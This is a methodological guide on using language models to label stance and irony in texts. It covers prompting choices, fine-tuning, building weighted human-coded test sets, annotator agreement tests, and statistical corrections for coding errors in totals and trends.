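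Part of the gain probably came from fewer abstentions. Guessing between left and right would score about 50%, but every model scored below that without a profile, probably because the prompt also allowed the answer "unknown". That answer could never be right because the researchers had removed users without a clear side. Grok 2 could have gained about 14 of its 38.5 points by guessing instead of abstaining.

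A bigger problem is that each post's correct label is its author's declared affiliation, which is the same for all of that author's posts. A program could ignore the post, copy the leaning from the profile, and be right whenever the profile was. Sucu and colleagues don't report how often the profile's leaning was right, or how well the models did from the profile alone. The models' scores differ too much for all of them to have copied the profile. But the test doesn't show that a profile helped any of them understand a post, and there are no separate results for sarcastic posts.

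The test also can't show the harm that profiles could do in a stance study. It still counts a Republican who attacks a Republican tax cut as "right", so it never penalises a model for assuming that everyone follows their party.

Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts about a tax cut, 500 from the right and 500 from the left. On the right, 400 posts favour the cut and 100 oppose it, while on the left 50 favour it and 450 oppose it. A model that labelled every post with the usual view of its author's side would be right 85% of the time, but wrong about all 150 posts whose authors disagreed with their side. Its labels would give a net stance of zero, when the true figure is −10 points.

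Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, measured how much a party's name can change the label a model assigns. They wrote five versions of each of 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos, one without a party and four that attributed it to different parties. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" became "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3 labelled each statement as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration.

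Naming the Greens raised the probability of a "positive" label by 13.9 percentage points, and naming the far-right Freedom Party raised the probability of a "negative" label by 17.2 points. In an earlier experiment with the same statements, naming these two parties also affected human coders' labels, but naming the two centrist parties did not. Naming the centre-left Social Democrats also affected the models' labels.

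Some of this is reasonable, since an "objective" policy may well mean stricter rules when the Freedom Party proposes it. But the same tendency would make a model more likely to misread a Freedom Party politician who sincerely welcomed immigrants. These models are from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may give more weight to the text.

### Details about the author and the target

Details about a text's author help much less when the correct label is the stance of that single text. In *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media*, Beck, Yazdani and colleagues (2026) added different kinds of background to prompts for four open-weight models of 14 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini wrote two of these kinds, a short description of the target and a note on how the target related to each tweet. The table shows the average change in macro-F1 points from adding background to prompts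 that already contained ten worked examples.

| Added to the prompt | US tweets on COVID-19 | 2016 stance contest | Tweets on company mergers | German tweets on COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Username | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | −1.3 |
| User's biography | +1.5 | +0.4 | −5.6 | −0.2 |
| User's other tweets | +0.8 | −5.2 | −6.5 | – |
| Description of the target | +2.9 | +4.0 | +0.2 | +1.9 |
| Note on the tweet | −0.4 | −2.6 | −5.4 | −3.3 |

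The labels were favour, against and none, except for the merger tweets, which had four labels. Only the description of the target helped on all four datasets. Without worked examples, it added 5.1 points on the 2016 tweets and 3.5 on the merger tweets, but lowered the score on the German ones by 0.4. The description should mainly help with texts that never name their target, because it gives the model the people, events and arguments that belong to the target.

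When a model was given the user's other tweets, it tended to find an opinion in a tweet that expressed none. On the US tweets about COVID-19, more than 90% of the correct labels that this context made wrong became "favour" or "against". Stating a German author's occupation or party, which the researchers had worked out from usernames and biographies, did not reliably help either.

Most kinds of background contained something useful, but the models did not reliably ignore it when it was unhelpful. On the 2016 tweets, the note on the tweet corrected 17% of GPT-OSS-20B's labels and turned 14% from right to wrong. The description of the target corrected 13% and made 8% wrong. On three of the datasets, the notes did more harm when their wording took a side, so a neutral description is probably safer.

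Background information from encyclopedias and the web can make models worse at detecting stance. Nguyen and Kim (2025), in *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?*, gave eight models Wikipedia excerpts or web search results about the target. Most scores fell, by widely varying amounts. The largest loss from web results was 18.3 points of macro-F1, for Claude 3 Haiku on tweets about COVID-19. When the researchers deliberately slanted the Wikipedia text, one small Llama model lost 27.9 points.

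The models tended to adopt the stance of the added background text, and the resulting changes to their answers were more often wrong than right. Telling a model to use the information without adopting its stance did not solve the problem. Even after two of the models were trained with the background included, it still lowered scores in 25 of 48 cases for the larger of two training set-ups.

A codebook definition is a safer source, because its author can say what counts as favour and against without arguing for either. In *Large Language Models Unpack Complex Political Opinions through Target-Stance Extraction*, Togay, Kunneman and colleagues (2026) added such definitions to prompts for Reddit posts averaging 106 words. The model had to choose the target from a list of 138, then label the stance as positive, neutral or negative. The definitions improved the choice of target more than the stance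 label. For Llama-3.1-405B, F1 rose from 0.66 to 0.70 for the target and from 0.80 to 0.81 for stance.

Adding nearby posts from the same thread raised Llama-3.1-70B's stance score from 0.78 to 0.84 but lowered GPT-4.1's from 0.81 to 0.78. It also made the prompts much longer. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored highest, reaching 0.87 with the definitions and one worked example for each stance. The test set had only 200 posts, and two annotators had agreed on every one, so these scores are little evidence of how well the models handle ambiguous texts.

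### Worked examples and debates

A worked example shows the model a text with the correct label, and often an explanation. It can clarify how to apply the labels where a definition is ambiguous. A debate among copies of a model should expose interpretations that a single answer would miss.

Published scores for these methods are hard to compare because researchers used different models and test sets. In *A Systematic Comparison of Prompting and Multi-Agent Methods for LLM-based Stance Detection*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore ran five methods on the same 15 models and tests. The tests covered 13 targets in three collections of tweets, plus the reader comments in VAST. Most tests used the labels favour, against and none, but one collection used only favour and against. The table shows average F1 out of 100.

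| Method | Calls to the model per text | 15 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 1 | 61.7 | 76.5 |
| One worked example with reasoning (StSQA) | 1 | 73.6 | 83.3 |
| Several examples with machine-written reasoning (Auto-CoT) | about 2 | 73.7 | 80.9 |
| Experts and advocates debate, a judge decides (COLA) | 7 | 68.9 | 73.2 |
| Four lines of reasoning, scored and combined (MPRF) | 12 or more | 62.9 | 71.5 |

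On every model with complete results, the better of the example-based methods beat the better of the two multi-agent methods, by 6.5 points on average. COLA, a multi-agent method that uses debate, beat the plain question on 13 of the 15 models, so it would look worthwhile in a study that compared it only with the plain question. It scored lower than the plain question on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, the two models with the highest plain-question scores.

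Much of the benefit of a worked example may come from explaining the target. On tweets about school closures during the pandemic, GPT-4o-mini scored 21.9 with the question alone and 69.3 with one example, and Llama-3.3-70B rose from 29.7 to 66.1. Without the example, the models probably misunderstood which side counted as "favour".

Examples help in some cases and hurt in others. They lowered accuracy on the hardest tweets that Niu and Zhang tested. Beck and colleagues found that ten examples raised GPT-OSS-20B's macro-F1 by 7 points on tweets about mergers, which have unusual labels, and by only 1 point on the 2016 tweets, but lowered it by 1 point on the US tweets about COVID-19. Researchers should probably choose examples that clarify an ambiguous rule in the codebook, since easy ones may not help.

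Extra calls also cost money. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) lists prices from about 4 cents per 1,000 texts for DeepSeek V3.2 to about $5 for Claude Opus 5. At the higher price, coding 100,000 articles once would cost about $500. A debate with seven calls per article would cost about $3,500 if each call cost the same, but probably more, because later calls include the earlier arguments.

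### Step-by-step reasoning

Asking a model to reason before it answers can make it less accurate, even though it should help with texts that need several inferences, such as the tweet about Monica Lewinsky's ex-boyfriend's wife. When Beck and colleagues told GPT-OSS-20B to reason step by step, without examples, its macro-F1 fell by 9.8 points on the US tweets about COVID-19 and by 8.9 on the 2016 tweets. All four of their models lost accuracy on these two datasets and on the merger tweets.

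Auto-CoT also uses reasoning, yet it was among the best methods in the comparison by Dai and colleagues. It differs in giving the model complete examples to imitate, which may matter more than the instruction to reason. The amount of reasoning also seems to matter. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) compares seven reasoning methods on ten models and five text-classification datasets. It reports that moderate reasoning helped, while long reasoning made results less stable, especially in smaller models. It also reports that the benefit depended on how subjective the task was.

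Another approach is to use a model trained to reason. Dai and colleagues compared ordinary Qwen2.5 models with versions trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. With Auto-CoT, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version scored 58.5 and the ordinary one 68.6. At 32 billion parameters the scores were close, at 75.1 and 76.4.

These small models imitate a larger model's reasoning, so they are a poor guide to full reasoning models. On the Reddit posts, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.84 for stance with a plain prompt and GPT-4.1 scored 0.81, a difference of about six posts in 200. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 on stance, but the matched comparison included neither model. It remains unclear whether examples still add ten points to models of that strength.

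### Training on labelled texts

In training, or fine-tuning, the researcher adjusts the model's parameters until its answers come closer to the correct labels for many example texts. This should correct errors that recur throughout a collection, such as treating a local style of praise as mockery, if the labelled texts include enough such cases.

Griswold and colleagues tuned separate models for Biden and Trump, each on 200 hand-scored tweets, with another 50 to check the training. Two people had scored the tweets from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). The researchers then tested the models on further tweets by ordinary users and reported the results as correlations between the models' scores and the human ones, not as accuracy.

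Without tuning, GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.78. Tuning improved this only slightly, and a prompt with four worked examples did almost as well. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained more from tuning. Tuning helped most on tweets that mentioned both candidates, where a model has to match each opinion to the right candidate. The researchers did not systematically test sarcastic tweets, so the gains may not extend to irony.

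They also tried to avoid hand-coding by using party membership as the label. A tweet about Biden by a Democratic member of Congress counted as favourable, and one by a Republican as unfavourable. This produced about 3,500 training tweets for Biden and 9,600 for Trump at almost no cost. Models tuned this way also improved on ordinary users' tweets, though usually less than models tuned on human scores.

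In a sample of 200 tweets by politicians, party membership correlated strongly with human scores (0.87). But using party membership as a label has the same weakness as using an author profile. It labels a Republican's criticism of Trump as support and trains the model to do the same. Members of Congress seldom attacked their own candidate during an election campaign, but the labels would be much less reliable in a party with open factions.

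Better models may reduce the need for training. In the tests by Nguyen and Kim, a small model trained on labelled tweets about COVID-19 had a macro-F1 of 82.7, and the best of eight language models without this training scored 71.0. The dataset has 6,133 tweets on four targets. In the later comparison by Dai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 85 on the same four targets with a single worked example. The two papers may not have used identical test tweets, but the trained model's advantage seems to have disappeared.

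### English, Lithuanian and Russian

Training may matter more in languages that models handle less well. Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė, Vaškevičius and colleagues collected about 1,000 texts in each of three languages from Lithuanian news sites and social media comments for *Understanding LLM Performance Gaps* (2026), a study for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence. Where a text referred to Ukraine, Russia, NATO, the USA or China, trained annotators labelled its stance towards that country or alliance as favour, against or none.

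The researchers tuned four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters using LoRA, which trains only a small number of added parameters. They also tried retrieval, in which the prompt includes the five labelled texts most similar to the one being coded. Tuning beat retrieval by 0.02 to 0.38 in F1, depending on the model and task, and retrieval beat a plain prompt by 0.07 to 0.20. The tuned small models also beat GPT-4.1, which the researchers had not tuned.

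The best weighted F1 for stance was 0.760 in English, 0.717 in Lithuanian and 0.695 in Russian. The English and Russian scores differ by 6.5 percentage points, although the report describes a gap of up to 9. A team coding 1,000 Russian posts a day would misclassify about 65 more than it would in English. The report puts this additional number at more than 300, which is roughly the total number of errors in Russian.

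Even the smaller gap is uncertain. The margin of error is ±0.138 for Russian, wide enough to include the English score, but only ±0.007 for English. The Russian margin comes from repeating the training with different random settings, so a researcher who trained a Russian model once could get a much better or worse one by luck. The texts in each language were also different, and the Russian comments may simply have been harder. Translating the same texts would help to separate the effect of language from the difficulty of the texts, although a translation can lose irony.

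### Lost authors and anonymous submissions

Author details are often missing even from recent material. Beck and colleagues tried to retrieve them for three English Twitter datasets, the oldest from 2016, but failed for about 80% of the tweets because users had deleted posts, made their accounts private or lost their accounts. Newspaper archives have the same problem with unsigned leading articles and letters signed with pseudonyms such as "A Ratepayer".

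A historian could build a profile for a famous columnist but not for most people who wrote a single letter. If the columnists' articles were coded with profiles and the letters without, a difference between the two groups could come from the coding method. The main count should therefore use the same kind of information for every text.

Researchers can give the model a description of the target for any archive. For an old newspaper, the description should explain what the target meant at the time and leave out later knowledge. A description of the electronic brain that mentions its eventual success could make a sceptic of 1955 look foolish or ironic. Knowing the newspaper's politics can also help, as with the mock praise of Porfirio Díaz, but it carries the same risk as a party label. Coding each article twice, with and without the newspaper's name, and having a person read those whose labels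 differ can limit this risk. That person should also read articles in which a newspaper is known to have departed from its usual line.

For anonymous submissions, a model has only the text and whatever the researcher tells it about the proposal. Guessing the writer's politics from the style would bring back the problem with profiles, and with less evidence. Training is possible, but it could require many labels if each provision is a separate target. At 200 labelled texts per target, a proposal with 41 provisions, the average in the American collection of Spangher and colleagues, would need 8,200 labels. Many of those provisions attract only one or two distinct comments, so a clear description and a well-chosen example are the only practical options for them.

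## Building a human-coded test set that contains the hard cases

A description of the target, a worked example or a round of training can help on one collection and hurt on another. To measure the effect, a researcher has to compare the model's labels with human ones on texts from the corpus under study. A random sample of that corpus contains very few of the hardest texts.

Suppose 2% of the articles in an archive are ironic. A random sample of 500 will contain about ten ironic articles, but could easily contain five or fifteen. If the model finds eight out of ten, its measured recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably consistent with the result, runs from 49% to 94%. If it finds 80 out of 100, the interval narrows to 71% to 87%. Finding 100 ironic articles by random sampling would mean coding about 5,000 articles by hand.

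These intervals use Wilson's formula, where p is the measured share, n is the number of texts and z is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is unsuitable for small samples. For eight out of ten it gives 55% to 105%.

### A sampling plan

The researcher starts by dividing the corpus into the groups the study will compare, such as decades and newspapers. Each group needs its own test texts, because a model's error rates can differ between newspapers. With 100 texts in a group, an accuracy of about 80% has a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points. Four decades and three newspapers make twelve groups, or 1,200 texts at that rate, so it helps to merge groups the study has no reason to separate.

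Next, the researcher sorts each group by likely difficulty. At least two models, preferably from different companies, label every text for stance and irony. Texts on which models disagree tend to be hard for people too. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60% on such texts.

The researcher then draws extra texts from those that a model flagged as ironic or that the models labelled differently. The sample must also include texts that no model flagged, because otherwise the test set would leave out any irony that every model missed, and measured recall would be far too high.

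Finally, each coded text gets a weight equal to the number of texts in the corpus that it represents. The weights correct for the deliberate oversampling of hard cases. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this kind of sampling for checking how platforms moderate comments. It points out that the weighted estimate stays unbiased even if the program sorted the texts poorly. People assign the final labels, so bad sorting only wastes some of their effort.

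The invented example below covers 20,000 articles about computers from one decade. A historian wants to know how much irony the study's main model finds, and uses a second model to help sort the articles. The historian has 500 articles coded by hand.

| Flagged as ironic by | Articles | Coded by hand | Ironic | Ironic and found by main model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 1,000 | 150 | 36 | 36 | 6.7 |
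| One model | 3,000 | 150 | 4 | 3 | 20 |
| Neither model | 16,000 | 200 | 1 | 0 | 80 |

The sample contains 41 ironic articles, whereas a random sample would have ten or so. The main model found 39 of them, an unweighted recall of 95%. After weighting, the archive contains an estimated 240 + 80 + 80 = 400 ironic articles, of which the model found about 240 + 60 = 300, so its estimated recall is 75%.

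Even that figure is uncertain, because each coded article in the last row represents 80 articles. Finding one ironic article in 200 is compatible with anything from 14 to 444 ironic articles among the 16,000 that neither model flagged. Even if the other two rows were exactly right, recall could therefore be as low as 39% or as high as 90%. If the historian coded 1,000 unflagged articles and found five ironic ones, the range would narrow to between 59% and 85%.

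A remedy that takes less work is to add a prompt that over-detects irony. GPT-4o's labels for the Latin American newspapers were too unreliable for counting ironic articles, but they would be useful for choosing which articles to code by hand. At the same error rates, if 2% of the articles were ironic, about 5.3% of those it flagged would be ironic, compared with 0.6% of the rest.

The same weights apply to stance. Suppose the main model's stance labels are right for 60% of the articles that both models flagged, 70% of those that only one flagged and 90% of the others. Its accuracy on the 500 coded articles would be 75%, but its estimated accuracy on the archive would be 0.05 × 60 + 0.15 × 70 + 0.80 × 90, or 85.5%.

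*Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) gives the variance of such an estimate as the sum of W² × V over the rows, where W is a row's share of the corpus and V is the variance of the accuracy measured in that row. Here the margin of error is ±3.5 points, whereas a plain random sample of 500 would give ±3.1. The extra hard cases therefore make the estimate of overall accuracy slightly less precise but provide much more information about irony.

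When the sorting works well, stratified sampling can make estimates for a rare category much more precise. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a model that finds passages on topics such as wages in records of conversations with firms. At a strict setting, it would assign only 7% of paragraphs to wages. In a simulation of a similarly unbalanced task, the researchers stratified the sample by drawing 60 texts from each of ten bands of the model's score. Random and stratified sampling both estimated recall correctly on average, at about 0.95, but the spread of the estimates was 0.034 with random sampling and 0.014 with stratified sampling.

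### Who should code, and how

Readers often disagree about irony, and careful definitions don't always prevent disagreement about other rhetorical devices. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of rhetoric in research papers on language technology, four people checked the same 151 items for straw men, meaning positions that a writer sets up only to knock down. They found 42, 7, 40 and 12, and Cohen's kappa between pairs of coders ranged from 0.10 to 0.27. A study with only one of these coders could have reported straw men in as few as 5% of the items or as many as 28%.

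Specialists are most useful where the meaning depends on outside knowledge, as with the mock praise of Porfirio Díaz, but they aren't always necessary. In three studies that *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* examined, the researchers' own coders disagreed with the original experts no more than they disagreed with one another. A historian could test whether a specialist is needed by having one code the same 50 articles as a trained student before deciding who should code the rest.

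At least two people should code each text without seeing each other's labels or the model's. They should also not know why a text is in the sample, since a coder who is told that a text may be ironic will look for irony. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a suitable procedure for revising a codebook. The researchers chose texts using disagreement between models, then shuffled them and hid the labels that had led to their selection.

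Shuffling also protects against changes in how coders apply labels over time. In the study of research papers, one coder marked passages as annoying more often in a second batch, coded on another day. If the first batch had contained texts from the 1950s and the second texts from the 1960s, this change could have looked like a historical trend.

The researcher should calculate agreement from the first, independent labels, because discussion will raise it. The coders can then discuss their disagreements, and a third specialist can decide any they don't resolve. The file should include every original label alongside the final one, with a short reason for each change.

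The specialists will still disagree on some texts. Dropping these texts makes the model look better, because they are probably among the hardest. It is safer to mark them "divided" and report results with and without them. Suppose 60 of 500 texts remain divided and the model is right on 396 of the other 440. Its accuracy is 90% on the settled texts. On all 500, it is between 79% (if all its labels for the divided texts are wrong) and 91% (if they are all right).

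With many coders, a statistical model can estimate how strict each one is and adjust for it. According to *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), the democracy index V-Dem combines the ratings of several experts per case in this way. With only two or three coders, such a model has little data for estimating how strict each one is.

### How a model's suggestion changes human labels

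People who check a model's labels to save time end up with different labels than people who code from scratch. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 online workers, who assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations. The main experiment used 200 excerpts from New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, with 20 possible labels. Five people coded each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels as text or already highlighted on the form.

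| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the majority's labels and GPT-4's | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's average F1 against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 (suggestions as text) |
| Excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 (suggestions as text) |

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its F1 rose by 0.32 only because the people it was compared with had seen its suggestions. The suggestions also changed New Yorkers' apparent motives for vaccination. Basing decisions on data went from the least common of the personal motives to joint second.

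Workers found the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not they were told that the suggestions came from AI. The suggestions didn't save them time, though an extra question about the quality of the suggestions may have slowed them down. The workers did feel more confident in their answers.

The experiment can't show which labels were better, because there was no independent answer to compare them with. Some suggestions may have pointed people to themes they had overlooked. But even if the labels improved, they could no longer provide an independent check on GPT-4.

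Even experts can be swayed by a model's suggestions. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators assigned topics to transcripts. Their labels matched the model's 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) cites an experiment in which wrong suggestions made people less accurate.

The design of the form can add to the problem. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who checked AI-generated labels for tables of emissions data left more errors uncorrected when they had to supply the right answer for each label they rejected. People with a more negative attitude to AI were more accurate, because they accepted fewer wrong labels. In a study of opinions about AI, coders' attitudes could therefore affect both how they read a text and how much they trust the model.

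A second model can't replace independent human coders. When Schroeder and colleagues scored Llama 3.1's labels, the average F1 was 0.62 against GPT-4's labels but 0.44 against those of the unassisted workers. A researcher who used GPT-4 to check Llama would have greatly overestimated its agreement with human judgement.

### The alternative annotator test

You can't tell from an F1 score whether a model is good enough, because human coders would not score perfectly against each other either. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a way to check whether a model represents a group of coders about as well as one of its members does. The test needs at least three human coders, and 50 to 100 texts are usually enough.

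The researcher sets one coder aside, say Anna, and compares both her labels and the model's with those of the remaining coders. Suppose that, out of 100 texts, Anna agrees with more of those coders than the model does on 16, the model agrees with more on 14, and they tie on 70. Anna then does at least as well as the model on 86% of the texts, and the model does at least as well as Anna on 84%.

The model is allowed to fall short by a margin, ε, because it is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for expert coders, 0.15 for other trained coders and 0.1 for online workers. The model "wins" against Anna if a paired t-test shows that its shortfall, here 0.02, is reliably smaller than ε.

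The researcher repeats this with each coder set aside in turn and applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits false wins across related tests. The share of coders the model beats is its winning rate, ω. The model passes if ω is at least 0.5, so with three coders it has to beat at least two.

The choice of the margin ε can decide the result. The model easily passes the comparison with Anna at a margin of 0.2 (t = −3.3) but fails at 0.1 (t = −1.5). The margin is wider for experts because their time is expensive, which means that a model can fall further short of experts and still pass. A historian should therefore choose ε before seeing the results and explain the choice.

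Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For nine of the datasets, at least one combination of model and prompt passed, but results varied within datasets. For photographs of skin lesions, the models passed the test for questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape. In a dataset closer to a historian's work, four trained annotators answered yes-or-no questions about how articles framed climate change, and GPT-4o outperformed all four.

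A program can pass this test without detecting a rare label. Suppose all three coders agree that 2 of 100 articles are ironic and the other 98 are sincere. A program that always answers "sincere" ties with each coder on 98 articles and loses on the 2 ironic ones. Its shortfall is 0.02, which is within a margin of 0.1, so it passes despite missing both ironic articles.

Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and propose weighting each text by the inverse of its label's frequency. The two ironic articles would then count as much as the 98 sincere ones together, and the program would fail. But a sample weighted this heavily carries only as much information as about eight equally weighted texts, so the researcher still has to find more ironic articles.

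*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to data in which different people coded different texts. The test repeatedly resamples the texts, draws three human labels for each and replaces one with the model's. The model passes only if the results reliably show that the replacement does not lower Krippendorff's alpha by a tenth or more of the human disagreement (1 minus the human alpha), so it fails if the results are too uncertain. About 100 texts are often enough, but tasks with only two labels need more.

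The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 20 datasets of text, images, sound and video. Models passed in 95 of 201 combinations when each used its best prompt. The test also worked well on one set of images with known answers, where eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

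One of the datasets is the irony corpus EPIC, on which alpha among the human readers was only 0.20. Replacing one human label with one from GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted to reason first, gave an alpha of 0.22, while using the small model Gemma 3 4B gave −0.06. GPT-5.6 therefore agreed with the readers about as much as they agreed with each other, but that agreement was low. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass when alpha is below 0.1.

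A similar problem affects simple comparisons of agreement scores. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a model coded how AI systems responded when users disagreed with them. On a four-way label for what happened to the disputed claim, the model's kappa with a human expert was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between two experts. The researchers took this as a sign that the distinction itself is difficult. But on responses where both experts agreed, the model matched them only 44.9% of the time, so it had difficulties that the experts did not. When the researchers reduced the four labels to two, the figure rose to 85.2%.

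Passing either test justifies using the model in place of another coder from the same pool. But neither test reveals mistakes that the model and the coders share, and a model can pass on the whole corpus while failing on one part of it. Calderon and colleagues recommend a separate test for each domain, which for a historian could mean each newspaper or period. If only one specialist is available, they suggest testing whether the model matches that specialist better than trained non-specialists do.

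### Repeated runs, reworded prompts and new versions

A model can also label the same text inconsistently. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) measures this by running the same prompt several times and by running differently worded prompts that mean the same thing. Each run is treated as a separate coder, so an agreement statistic can show how consistent the labels are. Across six datasets, small changes in wording sometimes made labels unstable, so a good score with one prompt could be partly luck.

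Irrelevant information can have the same effect. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model assessed business models. Adding a sentence saying that Peter Thiel or Elon Musk backed the business shifted the results by 12 to 13 percentage points.

*Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends a similar check and suggests that it can be a shortcut to judging reliability without validation. Unstable labels are a warning, but the check can't replace validation because stable labels can still be wrong. For example, the program that always answers "sincere" is perfectly stable but mislabels every ironic text.

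For a stance study, the researcher could run the test set three times with the final prompt and once with each of five paraphrases, then calculate alpha and net stance for every run. If net stance is +12 points with one wording and +4 with another, readers need to see both figures.

The researcher needs to check each new version of the model on the full test set, because versions can differ in how readily they answer "none". The researcher should also record the exact version and the dates of use, and code the whole corpus with one version. If the company withdraws that version halfway through, recoding the first half with the new version is safer than combining labels from both.

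### Benchmarks in the training data

Published scores can be too high if a model's training data included the test texts and their labels, a problem known as contamination. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) explains that researchers usually look for it by searching the training data for passages from the test. The developers of GPT-3, for example, searched for matching runs of 13 words. Outsiders can't do this when a company keeps its training data secret.

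The tweets from the 2016 stance contest have been public for a decade, so any current model may have seen them. *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?* (2023) raises the possibility that researchers also leak a test by sending it to the model. It found that ChatGPT's stance detection improved overall after an earlier paper had tested it on public stance data. Either contamination or ordinary improvements to the model could explain that.

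A newly coded test set avoids most of the risk. A model may have been trained on the old newspapers, but not on labels that didn't exist yet. The researcher should keep the labels offline until the coding is finished, then publish them so that others can check the work, although publication makes them less useful for testing new models.

### What a study should report

Overall accuracy can hide every problem described here, so a study should give these details for each label and each group of texts, such as a period, a newspaper, or the ironic and hedged texts:

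- The number of texts in the corpus, the number coded by hand, how the researchers chose them and their weights.
- Who the coders were, what they could see, how well they agreed before discussion and how many texts still divided them.
- A table of human labels against the model's labels, which readers also need for correcting totals.
- Precision and recall with confidence intervals, next to the score of a program that always gives the most common label.
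- The result of any replacement test, with ε or the equivalent margin and the reason for choosing it.
- The model's exact version, the dates, the full prompt and the range of results across repeated runs and paraphrases.
- Whether the test texts or their labels were public before the model's training ended.

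## How coding errors distort totals and trends, and how to correct them

A model that labels 97% of texts correctly can still shift net stance by several points, depending on which way its errors go. Suppose 400 of 1,000 texts support a proposal and 600 oppose it, so net stance is −20 points. If the model reads 30 ironic opposing texts literally, the totals become 430 in favour and 570 against, and net stance rises to −14 points. If it labels those 30 texts "none" instead, the totals are 400 in favour and 570 against, and net stance is −17 points. Literal readings shift net stance twice as far because each one adds a supporting text as well as removing an opposing one.

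Errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the model also miscoded 30 supporters as opponents, net stance would return to −20 points, but accuracy would fall to 94%. When a model reads irony literally, its errors cancel out only if the two sides write about the same number of ironic texts.

False abstentions do less harm when they affect both sides equally. A model that labels 30% of supporters and 30% of opponents "none" counts 280 texts in favour and 420 against, which again gives −14 points. Dividing by the 700 texts that received a stance label, instead of by all 1,000, restores the correct −20. This step does not correct literal readings, and it fails if the model wrongly labels one side "none" more often than the other.

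### Errors that change over time

A model's error rates can create a trend in an archive where nothing changed. The share of texts that a model calls ironic is:

measured share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Suppose 10% of a newspaper's articles are ironic throughout a century, and the model performs as GPT-4o did on the Latin American newspapers, with a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.29. It will label 34.1% of the articles ironic, 8% correctly and 26.1% wrongly. If the prose grows more modern and the scans get cleaner, the false-positive rate might fall to 0.15 in the later decades. The wrongly labeled share would then drop to 13.5%, and the total to 21.5%. A historian using these totals would report that irony had declined by more than a third.

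Constant error rates also shrink trends. With a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.29, each percentage point of real change moves the measured share by only 0.80 − 0.29 = 0.51 points. If the true share of irony doubled from 10% to 20%, the measured share would rise from 34.1% to 39.2%. Few readers would guess from that increase that irony had doubled, though they would get the direction right.

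### Correcting a measured share

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is with an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive and explain. It uses recall and specificity, the share of sincere texts that the model correctly calls sincere. Let m be the measured share of irony, p the true share, r the recall and s the specificity. Then:

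m = r × p + (1 − s) × (1 − p)

m = (1 − s) + p × (r + s − 1)

p = (m + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

With r = 0.80, s = 0.71 and a measured share of 34.4%, the true share is (0.344 + 0.71 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.71 − 1) = 0.054 / 0.51, or about 10.6%. The formula cannot be used when r + s = 1, because the model then flags ironic and sincere texts at the same rate and its labels contain no information about irony.

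The result is very sensitive to specificity. If the true specificity were 0.70, the corrected share would be 8.8%, and if it were 0.72, the share would be 12.3%. Researchers estimate both rates from a limited number of test texts, so the corrected share needs a margin of error that includes this uncertainty. Its variance is:

[m(1 − m)/n + r(1 − r)p²/a + s(1 − s)(1 − p)²/b] / (r + s − 1)²

Here n is the number of texts the model labelled, and a and b are the numbers of ironic and sincere test texts. For an archive of 20,000 articles and a test set with 53 ironic and 447 sincere texts, the corrected share is 10.6% ± 7.8 percentage points.

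If those 500 test articles are a random sample of the archive, the historian can get a more precise estimate by ignoring the model and counting the ironic articles in the sample. Finding 53 in 500 also gives 10.6%, with a margin of only ±2.7 points. The Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful when the historian can't estimate the true share from the test set alone, for example because the researcher deliberately added ironic texts.

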